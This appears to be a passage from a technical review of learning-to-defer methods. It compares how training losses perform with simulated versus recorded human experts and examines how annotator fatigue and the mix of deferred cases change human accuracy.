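The first term is ordinary cross-entropy and contains no human answers. The experts can influence the classifier only if the two parts of the network share features that are still being trained. For CIFAR-10H, Montreuil and colleagues froze those features and trained only the final layer, so their classifier learned exactly as it would have under separate training. The system is in effect a confidence comparison with several experts. Its lead over the other losses therefore means that near-separate training did better than team-optimized training.

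The simulated experts in the CIFAR-10 test are redundant because they are right on about 70% of images and tend to be right on the same ones. The table shows the decoupled system's lead over three other losses, in points of system accuracy. PiCCE, the loss of Liu and colleagues, rewards only one correct expert per example.

| Competing loss | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 5 annotators, CIFAR-10H | 20 annotators, CIFAR-10H |
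|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 10.3 | 20.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 5.8 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| PiCCE | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The leads shrink from between 6 and 21 points with simulated experts to about one point or less with recorded annotators. Most of that drop probably isn't due to the experts' mistakes being real. The classifier in the simulated test was right on 91% of images, so each unnecessary deferral to an expert with 70% accuracy lowered the expected accuracy. With 32 experts, the cross-entropy surrogate deferred on about 70% of images.

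On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, a system that always deferred was more accurate than the classifier alone, scoring 95% against 89%. A training method can therefore produce a poor classifier there without lowering the system's accuracy much. With 20 annotators, the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax was right on only 47% of photographs on average, but the system deferred on 99.8% of them and scored 94.9%.

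A third test by Montreuil and colleagues supports this explanation. It uses five trained models as experts to identify forest types from map data. These experts' mistakes don't follow a hand-written rule, but the best expert was right on 84.8% of cases, compared with 92.9% for a classifier working alone. The decoupled system beat the three losses in the table by 2.6 to 3.5 points, several times its lead on CIFAR-10H. But its own classifier was right on 94.1% of cases and the full system on 93.4%, so deferring slightly reduced accuracy.

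The CIFAR-10H experiment also contains fewer human answers than the phrase "real human annotators" suggests. Montreuil and colleagues chose individual crowd workers and filled in each worker's missing answers with predictions based on smoothed class frequencies. Each worker labelled 200 of the 10,000 photographs, so about 98% of the answers attributed to each one must have been generated. These generated answers, like the generated training answers of Bary and colleagues, can't reflect which photographs people find blurred or confusing.

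### A margin that survives on recorded data

Liu and colleagues' tests of PiCCE show a different pattern. PiCCE stands for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". Its loss rewards the expert that the network currently scores highest among those who answered correctly. If the loss were instead based on the highest-scoring of all the experts and rewarded that expert only when correct, it would jump whenever the top expert changed from a correct one to an incorrect one. Restricting the choice to correct experts removes the jump.

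The table shows by how many points PiCCE reduced the system error of the standard multi-expert losses. The first number in each cell is for cross-entropy and the second is for one-vs-all.

| Dataset | Experts | 4 experts | 8 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, specialists in two kinds of animal | Simulated | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 3.0 / 4.3 |
| ImageNet, specialists in five breeds of dog | Simulated | 0.6 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 10.5 | 6.7 / 24.3 |
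| MiceBone | Recorded | 0.7 / 1.2 | 3.4 / 3.7 | – |

The largest improvements are all on simulated data, but the simulated data also has the largest teams of experts. With eight experts, PiCCE helped more on MiceBone than on CIFAR-100, and with cross-entropy it also helped more on MiceBone than on ImageNet. The 3.4-point improvement on MiceBone amounts to about 52 of the 1,543 test images, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

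Recorded annotators may be a harder test than simulated experts for the standard loss, which divides the label probabilities by one plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. Experts who are good at everything therefore shrink these probabilities more than specialists do. One of the MiceBone annotators was right on about 86% of test images. If all eight were that good, the divisor would be $1+8\times 0.86\approx 7.9$ on a typical image. The CIFAR-100 experts merely guess on half of the classes, where the divisor stays close to 1.

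The results on Chaoyang are less informative. With the two recorded pathologists, PiCCE reduced the error by only 0.1 points with either loss, and the larger teams include simulated members. The systems were also wrong on surprisingly few patches, about 1.3%, even though Liu and colleagues put the two pathologists' accuracies at 87% and 91%. The low error rates may come from testing on the original test set, where every recorded pathologist is right by construction.

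PiCCE has its own weakness, which Montreuil and colleagues showed with data built for the purpose. When two experts are both right, the loss lowers the score of the one it doesn't pick. A specialist who is often right alongside a generalist can therefore be passed over permanently. In their simulation, PiCCE never chose the specialist on examples that both experts got right, while the decoupled system chose the specialist on 99.4% of them. On CIFAR-10H, PiCCE trailed the decoupled system by at most 0.8 points.

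Simulations therefore exaggerate only some differences between methods. They do so when one method exploits or mishandles a feature that the researcher built into the simulated experts but that people lack. PiCCE corrects a problem caused by having many competent experts, and recorded annotators also include many competent experts.

### Testing the explanations

Several features of the simulated tasks could explain why team-optimized training gains so much more on them. The experts' skill often follows class boundaries that a rejector can learn, the gap between their strong and weak areas is extreme, the classifiers are weak, and some of the data have a perfect solution by design. Comparisons that change only some of these features help to separate their effects.

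The two CIFAR-10 experiments with class experts come closest to a controlled test of classifier strength, because Mozannar and Sontag (2020) and Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used the same rule for the expert. The 2020 network alone was right on about 90% of images, and the cross-entropy surrogate beat confidence comparison by 0.9 points. The three-layer network used in 2023 was probably right on no more than about 75%, since selective prediction, which can be set never to defer, scored only 74.7%. With that network, the same surrogate beat selective prediction by 3.8 points and confidence comparison by 16.4.

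Both experiments had class boundaries and extreme contrast, so these can't be enough to produce a large gain. The comparison supports the explanation that weak classifiers leave more room for improvement, as Wilder and colleagues found when they varied the number of layers. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 experiment didn't include selective prediction and the 2023 figure for confidence comparison is suspiciously low.

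A weak classifier isn't enough either. For COMPAS, Mozannar and colleagues used a linear classifier and a linear rejector, as they did for the generated points, and the realizable surrogate did slightly worse than both separate methods. With about 200 defendants in each test set, a gain of a point or two could go unnoticed, but one of six to ten points would probably have shown. On ImageNet-16H, they trained only the last layer of the network. The surrogate's gain over confidence comparison was largest at the two highest noise levels, but its gain over selective prediction never exceeded 0.2 points.

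On the hate-speech tweets, the accuracy of the 2020 simulated experts differed by at most 15 points between dialects, and the gains over confidence comparison ranged from −0.2 to +0.5 points. With recorded coders, the realizable surrogate gained 0.3 points over the same baseline and the cross-entropy surrogate lost 0.8. Simulated experts with moderate contrast in accuracy thus produced gains about as small as those with real people, which supports extreme contrast as part of the explanation for the larger gains in other simulations.

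A second estimate by Palomba and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It uses only cases close to the threshold for deferring, and compares the system's accuracy just above the threshold, where the human answers, with its accuracy just below, where the classifier answers. This regression discontinuity design does not require the classifier's answers to the deferred cases, provided that the human's accuracy and the classifier's accuracy both change smoothly around the threshold.

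On the generated points, the accuracy gap between the simulated human and the classifier changed sharply with the deferral threshold for the system trained with the asymmetric softmax. The human was 36 points less accurate than the classifier at the threshold for deferring on 80% of cases, and 49 points more accurate at the threshold for 40%. On CIFAR-10H, the estimated gap for the realizable surrogate stayed within 6 points of zero at every threshold. The recorded test sets are small, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that skill is not as sharply divided between people and classifiers, and that moving a borderline photograph from one to the other has little effect on accuracy.

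The possibility of a perfect score explains only a small part of the gap. Removing that possibility reduced the realizable surrogate's gain over selective prediction from 9.7 to 8.2 points, and its gain over confidence comparison from 6.1 to 4.3. However, both versions of the simulation have two straight boundaries that match the shape of the models. Whether a perfect score is possible matters more when choosing among team-optimized methods. When it was possible, the mixture of experts had the highest score of all, 99.2%, while the cross-entropy surrogate did worse than confidence comparison. But the mixture of experts did badly in the CIFAR-10 simulation. It scored 55.0%, exactly what the simulated expert would score alone, so it probably deferred on every image.

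Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 results appear to contradict this pattern. Their gain over confidence comparison averaged 1.01 points with simulated experts on CIFAR-10 and was similar, at 1.20 points, with recorded annotators on CIFAR-10H.

The 2020 gain with simulated experts fits the explanation based on classifier strength, since the network was fairly good. The gain with recorded annotators has not held up in later comparisons using the same surrogate. The surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 96.3% in 2020, 96.0% in the benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues and 96.8% in the experiments by Palomba and colleagues. The confidence comparison baseline reached 95.1%, 96.8% and 97.8% in the same studies, so the surrogate's lead of 1.2 points became deficits of 0.8 and 1.0. The later experiments started from a strong pretrained network and had human answers for 7,000 training photographs instead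 of 5,000, which probably helped the baseline. The simulated and recorded gains were similar in 2020, but they may therefore have had different causes.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of class boundaries. In these papers, the experts whose skill follows class boundaries also guess outside their good classes, so learnable boundaries always come with very large differences in accuracy between classes. Switching to CIFAR-10H changes both the boundaries and the size of the differences, because the human's accuracy varies by only seven points between classes. Separating the two effects would require an expert whose skill follows class boundaries but varies only as much as a person's, such as a simulation fitted to a real annotator.

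## Changes in human accuracy that fixed labels miss

In tests on recorded annotators, researchers replay a stored answer whenever the system defers. The person gave that answer while labelling every photograph in a session, but in practice they would see only the cases that the system sends. Two studies from 2026 suggest that people's accuracy may depend on when they see a case and which other cases they see with it.

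### The assumption behind a replayed answer

Let $m_i$ be the stored answer to case $i$, and let $m_i(r)$ be the answer the same person would give if rejector $r$ chose which cases to send. Replaying stored answers assumes that

$$m_i(r)=m_i\quad\text{for every rejector } r \text{ that defers case } i.$$

Palomba and colleagues make the same assumption when they measure the effect of deferring. They give each case two possible outcomes, one if the classifier answers and one if the human does. The human's outcome therefore can't depend on which other cases the system defers, an assumption statisticians call "no interference".

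To measure system accuracy, it is enough to assume that people would get the same share of the deferred cases right as they did in the recorded annotations, even if some of their answers changed.

Even the weaker version may not hold. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that training uses every person's predictions on every case, so developers learn how people perform when they handle all the cases, but in deployment each person handles only some. Feedzai (2022), a fraud-detection software company, warned that people may also change their behaviour in response to the new way of assigning cases.

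A small drop in human accuracy could remove much of a reported gain. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on CIFAR-10H, the share of photographs deferred was about 28 percentage points higher under team-optimized training than under confidence comparison. If people were 3 points less accurate on deferred photographs than in their stored answers, the gain of 1.2 points would shrink by about 0.8 points.

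### Annotators whose accuracy drifts

Mou and colleagues used the order of answers in the raw CIFAR-10H records to split each worker's session in half. They found that 18 of the 2,571 workers were more than 10 points less accurate in the second half. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. Other workers did well on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops.

Chance may explain a few of these drops. A steady worker who is right 90% of the time would show a drop this large in about 0.7% of sessions. Such drops are rare in this dataset, but its sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and longer working days may have a stronger effect. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

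Their method lets the rejector take time into account. The ideal rule still compares the person's chance of being right with the classifier's confidence, but the person's chance changes over the session. If the classifier is 90% sure about a photograph, the system should defer to an annotator who is right 97% of the time, but not once that annotator's accuracy has fallen to 70%. Tracking time does not help if the person is always better than the classifier or always worse.

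Mou and colleagues built two versions. The per-step version has a separate "defer" output for each of 50 positions in a session. The recurrent version uses a network that keeps a memory throughout the session and also receives as input whether the person got the most recent deferred case right. The baseline uses the same 2020 surrogate loss but ignores the order of the cases.

This baseline is a form of team-optimized training, so an improvement over it is not a gain as the rest of this report uses the term. Mou and colleagues did not test confidence comparison or selective prediction. Separate training might benefit just as much from a time-aware estimate of human accuracy, since the ideal classifier is the same at every position.

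Mou and colleagues simulated experts based on three of the 18 workers to supply human answers for the training images. They calculated each worker's running accuracy over 20 answers and condensed the resulting curve into 50 steps. At each step, the simulated expert is right with the probability given by the curve, regardless of what the photograph shows.

Worker 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Worker 1004's accuracy briefly fell to about 15% and then recovered. Worker 54 declined in the second half of the session and partly recovered. Worker 454 passed six of ten attention checks, below the 75% that the creators of CIFAR-10H required. But Mou and colleagues count a loss of attention as a kind of drift.

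The systems were tested first with the simulated experts and then with the same workers' actual answers, replayed at their original positions. The table shows the improvement in system accuracy, in points, over time-blind deferral training, with 95% intervals for the replayed answers.

| Worker | Recurrent, simulated | Recurrent, replayed | Per-step, simulated | Per-step, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
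| 454 | +3.3 | +3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) | +3.5 | +4.5 (2.6 to 6.4) |
| 1004 | +2.2 | +1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) | +2.0 | +1.7 (0.0 to 3.4) |
| 54 | +0.9 | +0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) | +0.9 | +0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7) |

For the recurrent version, the simulation predicted the replayed improvement to within about half a point. The intervals are wide because each worker gave only 200 answers, so each photograph accounts for half a point. Worker 54's improvement of 0.8 points amounts to fewer than two photographs and could easily be due to chance.

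This suggests that a simulation fitted to measurements of a real person can predict results with real answers. In earlier studies, researchers invented the strengths and weaknesses of the simulated experts that produced large gains. Here the accuracy curves came from real workers, and the improvements also appeared with real answers, even though the simulation ignored which photographs each worker found difficult.

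However, three workers are weak evidence for a general rule. The test was also easier than it looks, because the same 200 answers supplied both the accuracy curve and the replay. In effect, the system had advance information about when each worker would make mistakes. CIFAR-10H has only one session per worker, so it can't show whether a worker's curve would look the same on another day.

Most of the improvement came from knowing when the expert's accuracy usually changes. In the simulated tests, withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the recurrent version's score by at most 0.36 points. Mou and colleagues also lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, a change that was absent from training. During those steps, the improvement fell from 2.2 to 0.7 points for worker 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.15 points for worker 54.

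Mou and colleagues also chose these workers because their accuracy drifted clearly, so the results don't show how much a system would benefit from tracking a typical crowd worker's accuracy. The benefit would be close to zero for a worker whose accuracy stays steady.

Their X-ray experiment illustrates how much the size of the drift matters. They took the drift's timing from a study of how radiology residents' reports changed over the working week, and scaled it to the range of accuracies of three radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. This drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they multiplied the swings within each day by six for one group of residents and by three for the other, and describe the result as a stress test. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses even larger drift, with simulated experts moving between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

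Even replaying real answers in order relies on part of the original assumption, because it keeps every answer at its original position, as if the worker had also labelled all the earlier photographs. If labelling makes people tired, a worker who receives only half of the photographs will be fresher near the end, so the system's decisions will change the accuracy curve.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate an expert whose accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls as the system defers more cases. On four image collections, a system that plans its deferrals around this pattern had an accuracy, averaged over coverage levels, 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best of four methods that ignore it. This could not have been tested on stored answers, because they don't show how well the same people would have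 done with less work.

### When deferral changes the mix of cases

Deferral also affects which kinds of cases people see. A classifier tends to be less sure about cases from classes that were rare in its training data, so it defers those cases more often. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this for the realizable surrogate, selective prediction and confidence comparison, with each system set to defer on about 10% of cases.

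In the NIH X-ray collection, 3.2% of the training films showed a pneumothorax, but the systems deferred on 38% to 48% of the test films that showed one. If pneumothorax is equally common in the test films, it would appear in about 12% to 16% of the deferred films, so a radiologist reading them would see it four or five times as often as in the whole collection.

The mix of deferred cases becomes lopsided when a class is common in deployment but scarce in training. Pesenti and colleagues removed most examples of the more common class from the Galaxy Zoo training data. That class's share of the deferred galaxies rose from about half to about 90% under the realizable surrogate and selective prediction, and from 46% to 67% under confidence comparison.

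They then tested whether such a mix affects people's accuracy. They recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 226, who each classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth. Participants knew that an AI model had deferred these images, but did not know the proportions and were never told whether their answers were right.

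All three groups saw images from the same pool of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies. Pesenti and colleagues picked these by hand from the galaxies that the realizable surrogate had deferred. They left out poor images, unusual views and galaxies on which fewer than 60% of the original volunteers had agreed. These exclusions make the comparison between groups cleaner, but they remove many of the contested galaxies that a real system would send to people.

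The table shows accuracy in percent. For non-smooth galaxies, the figures of 78% and 65% follow from the other figures for those groups.

| Mix of galaxies | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth, half non-smooth | 72 | 78 | 75 |
| 90% smooth | 62 | 86 | 65 |
| 90% non-smooth | 79 | 65 | 66 |

Both groups with a skewed mix did worse than the balanced group on the kind of galaxy they saw most, and these differences were statistically significant. They did better on the rare kind, though for smooth galaxies that difference was not significant. With both kinds weighted equally, average accuracy was 75%, 74% and 72% in the three groups, so participants could still tell the galaxies apart about equally well. Overall accuracy fell by 9 or 10 points because the mistakes had shifted to the common kind.

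Replaying the balanced group's answers would not have shown this. A tester using that group's accuracy on each kind of galaxy would predict an overall accuracy of 73% for the mostly smooth mix and 77% for the mostly non-smooth mix, but the actual figures were 65% and 66%. If a system defers on a tenth of all cases, errors of this size change its estimated accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points, which is more than the average gain from team-optimized training on recorded annotators.

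Replayed answers affect a comparison between two methods less if both defer a similar mix of cases, as the realizable surrogate and selective prediction did here. Confidence comparison deferred a more even mix, so replayed answers could make it look worse relative to the other two than it would in practice.

### Why people did worse on the common class

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants' expectations caused the mistakes. People who expect roughly equal numbers of both kinds may start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. Students taking multiple-choice exams do something similar when the correct answer is "B" many times in a row. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect.

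The participants' answers were closer to an even split than the galaxies were. The accuracies in the table imply that the group that saw 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. If this group had matched the balanced group's accuracy on each kind of galaxy, it would have answered "smooth" 67% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly during the session, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

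Pesenti and colleagues also found that in the two skewed groups, but not in the balanced group, participants' switches from one answer to the other were more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers. They treat this as exploratory evidence that long runs make people doubt their judgment.

But the same pattern would appear even if runs did not affect anyone's answers. In the mostly smooth group, "smooth" was right about 98% of the time and "non-smooth" only about 20%. Long runs were more often runs of "smooth", so the switches that ended them were more often to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. If every answer were independent of the one before, accuracy on switches would still fall from about 64% after a single answer to about 43% after a run of five.

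Research on rare targets offers another explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them, especially if they received feedback after every answer.

Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people who got no feedback instead began to include more borderline items in the rare category. Participants who saw few non-smooth galaxies may likewise have begun to treat faint irregularities as structure. Under both explanations, people would choose the rare category too often, so Pesenti and colleagues' accuracy figures can't distinguish between them.

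The effect may be weaker or even reversed in other tasks. In an online experiment with images of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that without feedback, the usual reluctance to report rare targets disappeared and slightly reversed, though the reversal was too small to be statistically significant. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that even without feedback, people still miss rare targets if they know how rare they are.

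Clinicians usually know when a case has been deferred to them. A radiologist who expects a pneumothorax in about 3% of films might be too reluctant to report one in deferred films, where the condition could be four or five times as common.
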